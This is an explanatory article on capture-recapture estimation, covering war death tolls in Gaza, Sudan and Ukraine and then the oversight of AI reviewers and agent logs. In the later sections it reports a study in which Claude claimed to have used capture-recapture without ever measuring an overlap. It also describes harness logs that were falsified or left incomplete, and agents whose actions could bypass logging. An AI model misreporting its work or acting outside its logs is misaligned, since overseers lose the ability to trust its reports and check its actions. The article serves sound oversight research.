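Another dispute concerns families that split up during the war. If a household of twelve became two, both could report the same death. DellaPergola had raised this objection to an early version of the study in 2025, and Spagat replied in *Haaretz* that, with about 400,000 households in Gaza, the chance of interviewing both halves was minuscule.

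His answer leaves a subtler problem, which is that a family that split in two had twice the chance of being in the sample. Suppose a fifth of families split and lost 6% of their members, while the rest lost 3%. The true death rate is 3.6%, but a survey that doesn't correct for the extra chance of selection would find 4.0%. There would be no bias if bereaved families were no more likely to split than others.

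The letter also finds large gaps between the survey's number of prisoners and outside figures. Spagat had argued in 2025 that errors about prisoners need not apply to deaths, since some families may believe that a dead relative is alive in prison. Such mistakes would make the survey's death toll too low.

### How much the agreement proves

Spagat and colleagues regard the similar undercounts, 35% and about 40%, as a rare case of one method confirming another. The capture-recapture study took two of its three lists from the ministry, and its main risks were bad matching and dependence between lists. The survey found deaths without using the ministry's lists, and its main risk was an unrepresentative sample. A mistake in matching names can't affect a household interview, so there is no obvious reason for both methods to come out too high.

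The two estimates aren't entirely independent, because both rely largely on what families in Gaza reported in online forms, obituaries or interviews. If many families described natural deaths as violent, both estimates would be too high.

The agreement is also looser than the two percentages suggest. Taken at face value, the 95% intervals imply that the ministry missed between 32% and 52% of deaths according to the first study and between 23% and 43% according to the second, so both exclude a complete count.

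The two estimated totals also imply 10,940 violent deaths between the end of June 2024 and early January 2025, slightly fewer than the 11,213 by which the official count rose. If both estimates were exact, the ministry would have missed 26,000 deaths in the first nine months of the war and none in the next six. This may be partly because the later official count includes older deaths that the ministry had added by then. But each estimate could easily be wrong by 10,000, so the difference between them is weak evidence about those six months.

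Studies that build on these estimates can't confirm them. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, calculate death rates and life expectancy in Gaza by dividing the reported deaths by the share of deaths that the ministry records. They base their assumptions about that share on earlier research, including the capture-recapture study, so an error in that study's estimate would carry over into theirs.

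## Sudan and Ukraine: totals that differ because sources count different things

The Sudanese army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, recorded about 19,000 deaths from political violence in Sudan in 2025. UCDP, the Uppsala database, which also records violent deaths in the war, recorded more than 70,000, almost four times as many. The totals differ mostly because of a rule about what may go into a database.

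### One city, 60,000 deaths

In October 2025 the RSF captured El-Fasher, a city in Darfur, after an 18-month siege. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab used survivors' reports, satellite images and other evidence to estimate that at least 60,000 people died violently there by the end of December, according to allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). UCDP adopted 60,000 as its best estimate and 75,000 as its high estimate. Without El-Fasher, its total for Sudan would be a little over 10,000.

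ACLED normally counts a death only if it can link the death to a discrete incident. A report that 60,000 people died across a city over two months doesn't qualify if it doesn't say how many died in each attack. UCDP enters such a report as a "summary event", a single entry for a longer period or a wider area. When an AI agent's log has one line for a whole batch of actions, an overseer must likewise choose whether to leave the line out or count it as a summary entry.

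To avoid counting anyone twice, UCDP subtracts deaths it has already recorded for the same place and period from the summary event's total. If it had already recorded 2,000 deaths from separate attacks in El-Fasher, the summary event would add 58,000 deaths instead of 60,000. Summary events make up about 8% of UCDP's entries, but a single one can include more deaths than all the other entries for a country combined.

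ACLED's incident records show how little of the killing such a rule may capture. From April 2023 to 24 October 2025, just before the city fell, ACLED (2025) recorded nearly 400 attacks on civilians in and around El-Fasher, with over 1,400 deaths. A month after the capture, ACLED's *Fighting moves to Kordofan as Sudan’s east–west divide solidifies* (2025) reported that RSF attacks had killed at least 4,000 civilians nationwide that year. Even if all 4,000 died in El-Fasher, the total would be a fifteenth of Yale's figure, though Yale's covers another month.

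The organisations also treat conflicting sources differently. ACLED publishes only the most conservative figure. For a single attack, UCDP also usually takes the lower of two credible figures as its best estimate, but it records the higher one in a separate column. This difference matters less for El-Fasher than it seems, because many of the low figures cover only the first days. CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* gives more than 6,000 deaths in the first three days and adds that the full toll is significantly higher, which is consistent with an estimate of 60,000 for two months.

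ACLED sometimes makes an exception when a credible report gives a large total for an area, and spreads the deaths over incidents already in its database. It did this for West Darfur after a Human Rights Watch report. It can't have done the same with Yale's figure of 60,000, because its total for the whole country is 19,000. If it did, each entry would look like a count of the deaths in one attack, even though nobody had counted them.

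ACLED says its figures are lower than others mainly because the others include deaths from hunger and disease. That can't explain the gap with UCDP, which also counts only direct deaths from violence. It also doesn't explain why *War-time mortality in Sudan*, a capture-recapture study, estimated 26,024 violent deaths in Khartoum State alone in the first 14 months of the war. That is more than ACLED recorded for all of Sudan in the same period, although the study's 95% interval is wide, from 12,571 to 58,704.

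Outside El-Fasher, ACLED recorded more deaths than UCDP unless about 9,000 of ACLED's 19,000 deaths were in the city, so we can't conclude that ACLED is always the more cautious of the two. UCDP can leave out an event when it is unclear which armed group was involved. UCDP took its figure of 60,000 from Yale, so it doesn't confirm Yale's number. UCDP found supporting reports from Sudanese media, aid groups and UN agencies, but if Yale's number is wrong, UCDP's total is wrong by about as much.

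### Turning one number into a range

UCDP's low and high estimates are not an error range, although they look like one. In three quarters of its entries, the low, best and high figures are identical because only one trusted source gave a number. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns any figure in the database into a range of plausible values.

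The model is based on the judgments of UCDP's own staff. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes a survey of 13 of the people who code the data. They saw 19 reported death counts, from 0 to 100,000, and judged how likely the true number was to fall in various ranges. For an event with 13 reported deaths, one coder gave a 64% chance that exactly 13 people had died, a 12% chance that 4 to 12 had, and a 19% chance that 14 to 24 had. The coders also know conventions that other users of the data may not, such as entering 3 when a news report says "many" people died and 24 when it says "dozens".

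Vesco and colleagues then fitted curves to the answers. For a reported number y, the model gives some probability that y is exactly right. Otherwise the true number comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. Its peak μ and spread β depend on y:

ln(μ + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933 × ln(y + 1)

ln(β) = −0.307 + 0.831 × ln(y + 1)

Because 0.933 is less than 1, the upward correction shrinks in percentage terms as the reported number grows. An event with 10 reported deaths is corrected to about 15 on average, and one with 100 to about 131. At around 23,000 the correction disappears, and above that the model's estimate is slightly lower than the reported number. For Syria in 2020–2022, where UCDP had recorded many small events, the model's total was almost 60% above the recorded one. For Ethiopia the two totals were about the same, because a single entry held 75,340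 deaths.

Sudan in 2025 resembles Ethiopia. With the preprint's coefficients, a report of 60,000 deaths yields an average estimate of about 57,000, with a 95% range of roughly 44,000 to 74,000. These coefficients appear to be for fighting that involves a government, so they are only a rough guide to a massacre of civilians. When Vesco and her team applied their model to the whole country, they concluded that the 2025 toll could be as high as 100,000, which is the top of a range rather than a best estimate.

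There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on such a range. The preprint's formula gives about a one-in-three chance that exactly 60,000 people died, which is implausible for a round number. It also gives a 48% chance that fewer died, although UCDP tells its users that a toll below its best estimate is very unlikely. The researchers tested how well the model predicted the answers of a coder left out of the data, but not how often its ranges contained the true toll. The model can't add deaths from attacks that no source reported. It also draws the error for each event separately before adding up a country's total, so many of the errors cancel out. If reporters undercount every attack in a war for the same reason, the range will be too narrow.

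### Counting soldiers by their inheritances

Russia has published no figure for its military deaths in Ukraine since September 2022, as Hancock (2026) notes in *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*. The independent Russian news outlets Meduza and Mediazona found an indirect source in the state's public register of inheritance cases. The register includes people who left significant assets but gives no cause of death.

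Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers also keep a named list of soldiers whose deaths they have verified. The journalists look these soldiers up in the register to work out what share of dead soldiers in each age and social group have an inheritance case. If 58% do, each case stands for about 1.7 deaths. The journalists are again using the two-list formula, and they assume that soldiers on the named list are as likely to leave an inheritance as other dead soldiers in their group. Prisoners sent to the front rarely leave one, so their cases get a higher multiplier.

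Meduza's *Bring out your dead* (2023) gives an early estimate of roughly 47,000 deaths. By May 2026, Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) put the figure at 352,000 up to the end of 2025. About 90,000 of these were men whom courts had declared dead or missing, or whose deaths officials had registered at least 180 days late. Often the army had not recovered the body, or nobody had identified it.

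The journalists estimated the late deaths in two ways. The register had 52,000 more late cases than usual, which the normal multiplier turned into 90,000 deaths. The surge appeared among men but not among women, as Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026) reports, so a general change in how notaries register deaths can't explain it. Court records gave a similar number. Petitions to declare people dead or missing rose from about 8,100 a year to 22,900 in 2024 and 79,800 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026). The excess over the two years is:

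22,900 + 79,800 − 2 × 8,100 = 86,500

The match between 90,000 and 86,500 is partly luck. A court may receive two petitions for one soldier, first to declare him missing and later to declare him dead. After removing every petition that could be a duplicate, Mediazona was left with 61,800. The register also includes soldiers whose bodies came back late in an exchange, with no court involved. The two numbers therefore measure overlapping groups, and the journalists chose the upper end. Such checks may become harder, because courts began removing the petitions from their public databases after Mediazona reported on them.

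### The leaked database

On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, said they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. They gave journalists nearly all of the country's death registrations since the start of 2021. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes 29.7 million records in one batch and 15 million in another, with several versions of almost every death. After removing duplicates, the journalists were left with 11,658,178 deaths from all causes.

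They compared the data with their named list, the inheritance register, other leaked registry files, court rulings and Rosstat's published statistics. Rosstat's records contain no names but include details such as dates of birth and death. The named list was an especially good test because some of its entries were unpublished, so a forger could not have copied them. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that nobody could have faked so many matching records.

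Matches show that the matching records are real, but someone could still have added fake ones. A large addition would show up in a comparison with Rosstat's published totals, but only for deaths up to mid-2025, when the agency stopped publishing mortality data. For later deaths, the evidence that the database is genuine comes from the other comparisons. Even a genuine database can list the wrong cause of death.

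The hacker group Cyber Partisans counted 393,881 people whose recorded cause of death was combat or its consequences. h.ua's *Хакери оцінили втрати Росії у понад 390 тисяч осіб* (2026) reports that Silent Crow, another hacker group, got 450,100 from the same data by adding deaths in terrorist attacks, non-combat deaths of soldiers, and unexplained deaths of Russian residents in Ukraine. Some people in that last group could be civilians. Meduza and Mediazona later counted 490,000 registered military deaths, using their own classification of causes and another month of records.

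### Deaths that nobody has registered yet

All these counts leave out soldiers who have died but whose deaths are not yet in the database. The simplest correction uses the speed of past registrations:

estimated deaths = deaths registered so far / share normally registered by this point

Suppose the database has 600 soldiers who died six months ago, and in the past 75% of deaths were registered within six months. Dividing 600 by 0.75 gives an estimate of 800 deaths. If officials now work faster and register 80% in that time, the true number is 750. But if easier rules also allow families to register deaths that would once have gone unregistered, the old records will make the estimate too low.

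Russia simplified the procedure for declaring someone dead. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) objects that the news outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe, which estimated 670,000 deaths, apparently didn't allow for the resulting changes in how quickly people were declared dead. Another outlet, iStories, estimated 611,000 but left out everyone a court had declared dead. Including those people, more than 40,000 of the registered deaths, would bring its total above 650,000.

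Meduza and Mediazona combined the leak with other sources and used actuarial methods, which insurers use to estimate claims that nobody has filed yet. They estimated more than 700,000 deaths, of which roughly 210,000, or 30%, come from a model. Meduza acknowledges that the choice of model is a matter of judgement. Errors in the records can also distort the estimate, because Rosstat sometimes filled in the date of registration when the day of death was blank, which makes a late registration look immediate.

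### What to match before comparing

| Total | Whose deaths | Up to | Deaths not yet registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352,000 | Male citizens aged 18–59 killed in the war | End of 2025 (late cases: mid-2025) | Left out |
| 393,881 | Russians with combat or its consequences as the recorded cause | End of August 2026 | Left out |
| 450,100 | The same, plus other military deaths, terrorist attacks and unexplained deaths in Ukraine | End of August 2026 | Left out |
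| 490,000 | Service members | End of September 2026 | Left out |
| Over 700,000 | Service members | End of September 2026 | Estimated |

Mediazona concluded that the leak showed the earlier estimates to be largely accurate, and if anything too low for missing soldiers. A reader who saw only the headlines might think the journalists had doubled their estimate in six months because the old method had failed. The totals in the table can't be used to check whether it did, because the newer ones cover nine more months of war and a wider group of people, and the largest includes deaths that the earlier method never tried to count.

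Before calling two totals inconsistent, a checker has to match the population, period, definition and reporting delay. The leaked records make this possible for the inheritance method because they include demographic details and the dates of death and registration. The fair comparison for the 352,000 is the number of men aged 18 to 59 in the database who died in the war by the end of 2025 and whose deaths officials had registered when the journalists made their estimate, with the late cases cut off at mid-2025. If that number were 250,000 or 450,000, the inheritance method would have been badly wrong.

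## AI reviewers: estimating the errors that nobody found

When two reviewers check the same document, their findings can serve as the two lists in a capture-recapture estimate of the errors that both missed. Unlike most sources on a war, the reviewers are at least looking for the same kind of thing in the same pages. An overseer could use the estimate to judge whether AI reviewers have checked a document thoroughly enough.

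### Easy faults and hard faults

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Stephen Eick and four colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate catch. Eick's team applied it to 13 review sessions of software requirements and designs, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knew how many faults those documents contained, so the sessions couldn't show whether the estimates were right. Briand and colleagues later ran two experiments on documents with 15 to 29 known faults. The original authors or developers had found these faults, and the researchers put them back in.

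Dependence between reviewers is where the method breaks, according to Theodoro, who cites both Eick's paper and a 2004 review of ten years of research by Håkan Petersson and colleagues. Reviewers can be dependent without ever speaking to each other, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a document has 100 faults, and each of two reviewers independently finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer then finds 50 faults, and they have 34 in common:

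50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74

They have found 66 different faults, so the estimate implies that eight remain. In fact 34 do, and 32 of those are hard.

Giving the reviewers different specialities makes the estimate too high. If half of 100 faults concern security and half concern accounting, one reviewer might find 80% of the security faults and 20% of the accounting faults, while the other does the reverse. Each finds 50 faults, but they have only 16 in common, so the estimate is 156.

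### Security audits and wrong labels

Both problems can affect AI reviewers. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT (2026) estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. The model examines the application through several "lenses", and VSAT treats each lens as a separate list, as Theodoro describes. Lenses for different kinds of flaws will overlap too little, like the two specialists. But if the same model applies every lens, any flaw it can't recognise will be missing from every list. The two problems push the estimate in opposite directions, and the overlap doesn't show which is larger.

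Parit Kansal's 2026 study had language models look for wrong labels in a dataset. Theodoro reports that the resulting intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count of the errors found. For example, if one judge flags 30 labels, another flags 20 and they agree on only two, Chapman's version of the formula gives 216 errors, with a 95% interval of about 29 to 403. But the judges have flagged 48 different labels between them, and if all of those are wrong, 48 is a better minimum than the interval's 29.

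### A proof with a complete record

Estimates of missed errors are hard to test because the true number is usually unknown. Takamatsu and colleagues found a case with a known total, although it involved uses of definitions, not errors. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof filled about 175,000 files, and some 200 volunteers began to remove parts that nothing else used. One of the researchers in the study deleted eight definitions and lemmas as unused, then had to restore six because a text search had missed where they were used.

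The researchers picked 1,000 files at random and counted each definition or lemma that a file used from another file. Their first list came from the compiled version of the proof. It had 74,660 entries, and they treated it as the truth. Their second list came from a simple program that searched the source text for matching names. It proposed 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 were real. The two-list formula gives:

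74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025 ≈ 91,300

This is 22% too high, and the 95% interval of 90,654 to 91,930 is nowhere near the truth.

False matches caused all of the excess. When one list is complete, the estimate always equals the true total divided by the share of the other list that is correct, which was 81.8% here. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that this follows from algebra. The search missed 84% of the real uses, but this did not affect the estimate. In a more careful search, 87.4% of the matches were correct, and the estimate was still 14% too high.

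So the study measures the effect of false matches exactly but gives little evidence about how well the estimate would work with two incomplete lists. A fairer test, which the researchers left for later, would use two text searches and compare the estimate with the compiled record. Both searches would still miss the uses that Lean fills in automatically, because these never appear in the text. The best search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses, some of them probably for this reason. No estimate based on the text could include such uses, just as an estimate based on reviewers leaves out any error that none of them could have found.

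### Findings that never recur

Ecologists have long known that misreading an animal's DNA can create a "ghost", a record of an animal that doesn't exist and so will never be caught again. An AI reviewer that invents an error creates the same kind of false record. If a document has 100 real errors and two reviewers each find 50, with 25 in common, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is correct. If each reviewer also reports ten errors that don't exist, and they invent different ones, the estimate rises to 60 × 60 / 25 = 144. If they both invent the same ten, it rises only to 60 × 60 / 35, or about 103.

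Security reviews by language models seem to produce many findings that don't recur when the review is repeated. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models scan the same JavaScript code five times with the same instructions, then compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner made by their employer, the security company Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once.

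Repeating a scan is a poor substitute for a second reviewer because it can skew the estimate of undiscovered flaws in either direction. An unmatched finding can be real, and one exposed a likely gap in Snyk's own product. But if most of the 80 were false, they would make the estimate much too high. The matched findings were so stable that an estimate based on them would be close to zero, even if the model missed the same flaws in every scan.

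Takamatsu and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of matches and reporting how many are correct. In the example with different invented errors, such a check would show that about five in six findings were real. Reducing both lists from 60 to 50 brings the estimate back to 100. The correction requires verifying some findings, so it doesn't help when nobody can verify any.

### Files with many flaws

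A reviewer's success rate can also depend on how many errors there are. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert one, three, five or nine security flaws into files of real code. They then asked five models to name every type of flaw in each file. The table shows the share that two of the models found.

| Flaws in the file | Llama-3.3-70B, C | GPT-4o-mini, C | Llama-3.3-70B, Python |
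|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 89.9% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 52.7% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 29.6% | 59.4% |

The share fell steadily in C but not in Python. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues), a later version of the study, reports that the models rarely named a flaw that wasn't there but left out more of the real ones. On JavaScript, Mistral-3.2-24B gave a complete and correct list for 95.8% of files with one flaw and 5.2% of files with nine.

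All five models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The model that inserted the flaws may also not have inserted all nine, in which case some of the flaws counted as missed never existed. The published tables also contain an error. Mistral's 20 results for Python are identical to its results for C to the last digit, which can't be a coincidence.

If the pattern is real, an overseer who tests a reviewer on files with one planted flaw each will be misled about how it performs on files with many. Llama would catch 94% of the planted flaws in such a test in C. It would find only about four flaws in a file with nine, but the overseer would conclude from the test that it had found nearly all of them.

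Capture-recapture doesn't need a success rate from another test, but its estimates are wrong when it combines files in which reviewers find flaws at different rates. If 900 C files have one flaw each and 100 have nine, two independent reviewers who both find flaws at Llama's rates would together find about 1,538 of the 1,800 flaws. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 1,612, which implies that about 74 flaws remain instead of 262. The estimate would probably be worse with real models, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Estimating the two groups of files separately would solve the problem, but the overseer doesn't know which files have nine flaws. Estimating every file separately would mean using lists with only a few findings, or none.

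### When one reviewer finds nothing

If one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds none, Chapman's formula gives:

(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12

When the second reviewer lists no errors, the corrected formula returns the length of the first reviewer's list, whether that is 12 or 500. The usual variance formula gives zero, so a list of 12 makes it look certain that the document contains exactly 12 errors. But the second reviewer may have crashed before opening the file, in which case its empty list adds no information. The uncorrected formula is safer here because it divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

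The same thing happens whenever one list contains everything on the other. If the second reviewer finds only one error, and it is among the first reviewer's 12, the estimate is again 12. But if the document had 24 equally obvious errors, that one finding would still be among the 12 half the time. An overseer who runs the formula automatically over thousands of files should therefore set a minimum number of findings for each reviewer, and record no estimate for files where either reviewer falls below it.

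### Errors seen only once

A related method uses the number of times each error turned up. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ things seen exactly once / all observations

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use reports from test users to estimate this probability for software that is about to go on sale. If test users have sent in 500 reports, and 20 defects appear in only one report each, then about 4% of future reports should involve a defect that nobody has seen. They consider a probability more useful than a count of defects for deciding on a release, since ten defects in an obscure menu will trouble fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

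The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so a developer can't rely on the estimate from one sample as a safe maximum.

The method also needs a record of every report of a defect, including duplicates. If someone has merged the duplicates, each defect appears once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next report will describe a new defect.

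With AI reviewers, repeated scans can take the place of users. In the Snyk experiment, 80 unmatched findings each appeared in only one of five rounds of scans, an average of 16 per round. A sixth round would probably have added almost as many new findings, but the calculation doesn't distinguish real flaws from invented ones.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) removed invented answers before counting. They asked models to name theorems or diseases thousands of times, checked the answers against reference works, and used a refined version of Good-Turing to predict how many more real ones would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o named 702 real theorems, and they estimated that it could name 1,189 in total.

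Some published estimates contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues estimated 1,723 diseases that affect specific parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The first group is part of the second, so at least one estimate is wrong. Predicting so far beyond the data can evidently produce large errors, even when every item counted is real.

### Why models make up birthdays

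Good-Turing can also predict how often a model will state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because many texts mention it, but it can't work out a birthday that never appeared in its training data. The share of facts that appeared exactly once in that data indicates how often the model will need one that never appeared. If the model states birthdays as readily as its training text does, it will have to guess the missing ones, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

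As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is more cautious:

error rate ≥ s − 2 / w − (35 + 6 × ln N) / √N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples, but 18% for 100 million.

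The result applies to base models, which have been trained only to imitate text. A model can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays, but its δ will then be large. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for a finished assistant. Even for a base model, an overseer would need the training data to make the estimate, and would learn roughly how many answers were false but not which ones.

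### A method named but never used

An AI system may also report a capture-recapture estimate itself, and the overseer then has to know whether it really made one. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to estimate how many valuable documents a collection of sources contained, though it could read only small samples. Its instructions were to use capture-recapture, because some sources held copies of the same documents.

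Claude read about 30 documents from each source and judged how many were valuable. It then assumed that each source held about 100 documents and scaled up. It said it had used capture-recapture, and it reported 108 valuable documents, with a range of 75 to 145, when the true number was 1,505.

A second AI system noticed the problem without knowing the right answer. It read the record of each step and found that Claude had never measured an overlap. Claude had downloaded digital fingerprints that would have identified the copies but had not used them. The arithmetic was correct, so redoing the sums would not have exposed the mistake.

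With this criticism in its instructions, Claude tried again. It drew 450 times from the largest source and got 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. The formula behind the Colombian minimum then gives:

391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

Wang and colleagues also give 1,498 as the true size of that source. An exact match from such a small sample would be very unlikely, so one figure may be a copy of the other.

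Claude's new total was 2,471 valuable documents, with a range of 2,129 to 2,813. The relative error was smaller than before, but the total was still 64% too high, and the range again missed the true number. By the paper's figures, the sources and a purchased package held about 2,600 documents, so a total of 2,471 would mean that nearly all of them were valuable. In the first run, however, Claude had judged only nine of 30 documents from the largest source to be valuable. In the second run, Claude may have estimated the number of documents without allowing for their quality.

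Wang and colleagues gave similar criticism to AI systems after 434 flawed runs on various tasks. The new attempts scored higher in 204 cases and lower in 86. They did not repeat the runs without the criticism, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

An overseer who can't see the record of a run can still ask how long each list is and how many entries the lists share. If asked this after its first attempt, Claude would have had to admit that it had no overlap to report, or make up a number.

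## AI agents: estimating the actions that no log recorded

An overseer can't tell from an AI agent's log whether any of its actions are missing. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or editing a database. Its log usually comes from the harness, the program that passes the model's instructions to the tools. In November 2026 Theodoro published five studies of whether capture-recapture can estimate how many actions are missing from every log. They are probably the most direct test yet of the method as a way to oversee AI. Theodoro preregistered the studies, fixing the plan and the standard for success before collecting the data.

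### A genuine log can be incomplete

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain. But if the harness never writes an entry, the chain stays intact. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a protected agent log that exposed every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. They state that ensuring the log is complete is not one of their goals.

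*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have sent the email from the agent's account.

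Zhao also proves that better signatures can't solve this. Suppose an agent sends three approved emails and logs them all. In a second case, it sends the same three plus an unapproved one that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who accepts the company's claim based on the log in the first case must also accept it in the second, where it is false. Telling the cases apart requires a record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would settle such a claim.

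Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on real software in *Hearsay*. They made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, either by leaving out a reply from the model or by inventing a sentence, and the log's hash chain still passed verification every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. One of them, SWE-agent, omits entries even when no one tampers with it. In 19 of 28 runs, it refused a reply from the model, for example because the reply contained several tool calls, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The missing entries were refused requests, not actions, but nothing in the records showed that they were missing.

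### When the overseer can simply count

Dai and colleagues solved the problem by keeping a second record outside the harness of everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process the agent starts, and every file it changes. Comparing the two records entry by entry shows what the harness left out or made up, so an overseer who has both doesn't need to estimate anything. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

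A trusted counter could also reveal missing log entries. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose numbering the entries on each channel that an agent uses, such as tool calls or messages to other agents. If entry 43 goes missing, the jump from 42 to 44 reveals it. But an action taken through a channel without a counter gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

Gaps also can't show entries lost at either end of a sequence. Microsoft found this when it measured how many reports from Skype's apps never arrived. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) compared gaps in the numbering with a reliable list of calls from Microsoft's own servers. The gaps always gave a lower estimate of the loss than the server list did, especially for people who made few calls. If an app sends ten numbered reports and numbers 1, 5 and 10 disappear,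 Microsoft sees 2 to 9 with one gap and estimates a loss of one in eight instead of three in ten.

Theodoro's studies cover agents whose overseer has neither a counter nor a complete second record. Several programs act at once without numbering their actions in a shared sequence, and every log loses entries.

### The live experiment

In the fifth study, two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, which came from the models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3. One program's calls went through a gateway and the other's did not. All the calls reached a central service, which kept a full ledger. The ledger supplied the true count, and the estimate made no use of it. Instead, the estimate relied on three incomplete sources:

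- the two programs' own reports of the calls they made;
- access logs from the software that received the calls;
- an end-state record of what the database and the outbox contained when the run was over.

The reports passed through one relay and the access logs through another. In the main version of the experiment, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The programs stopped trying to send some reports after several failed attempts, and the log relay skipped the lines written during the outage. No part of the software was designed to delete entries, and all the settings were the defaults.

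Unlike the telemetry (the reports and access logs), the end-state record doesn't pass through a relay, so a relay outage can't affect it, but it shows only the latest change to each item. If an agent creates a customer record, corrects the address and then deletes the record, the telemetry may contain all three actions while the end state contains none. About 40% of the recorded actions left no trace in the end state, because Theodoro had chosen tasks in which later steps often undid earlier ones.

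Each run lasted about two minutes and included 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of these, or about 23 per run, appeared in none of the three sources.

### From three sources to one estimate

The same outage affects the reports and the access logs, so the estimator combines them into a single telemetry list. It uses the end state as the second list. Suppose a run produces these counts:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
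|---|---|---|
| In the telemetry | 190 | 130 |
| Not in the telemetry | 14 | ? |

Of the 320 actions in the telemetry, 190, or 59%, also appear in the end state. If the end state contains the same share of the actions that the telemetry missed, then 14 is 59% of about 24, and about ten actions are in neither:

14 × 130 / 190 ≈ 9.6

Adding these to the 334 recorded actions gives a total of about 344. The two-list formula gives the same answer, since 320 × 204 / 190 is also about 344. The equivalent log-linear model, of the kind used in Peru, has an interaction between the reports and the access logs but none between either of them and the end state. The estimate assumes that whether an action is lost from the telemetry has no bearing on whether it appears in the end state.

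An outage removes a stretch of actions from every running session, so losses come in clusters. An interval calculated as if each action were lost independently is too narrow. Theodoro therefore measured how much the pattern of recorded actions varied between sessions and widened the interval if the variation was greater than chance would explain. If the variation is four times what chance would produce, the interval becomes about twice as wide.

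### How often the interval held the true count

Theodoro planned 300 runs with both relays down and set a target of at least 90% interval coverage at the low end of the uncertainty range. Before looking at any estimates, Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, such as calls made more than a quarter of a second late. In the other 277, the interval contained the true count 269 times, or 97.1%. The low end of the range was 94.4%, which met the target.

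The plan also required a second figure that counts every excluded run as a failure. That figure is 269 out of 300, or 89.7%, with a range of 85.7% to 92.6%, so it does not show that the method reaches 90%.

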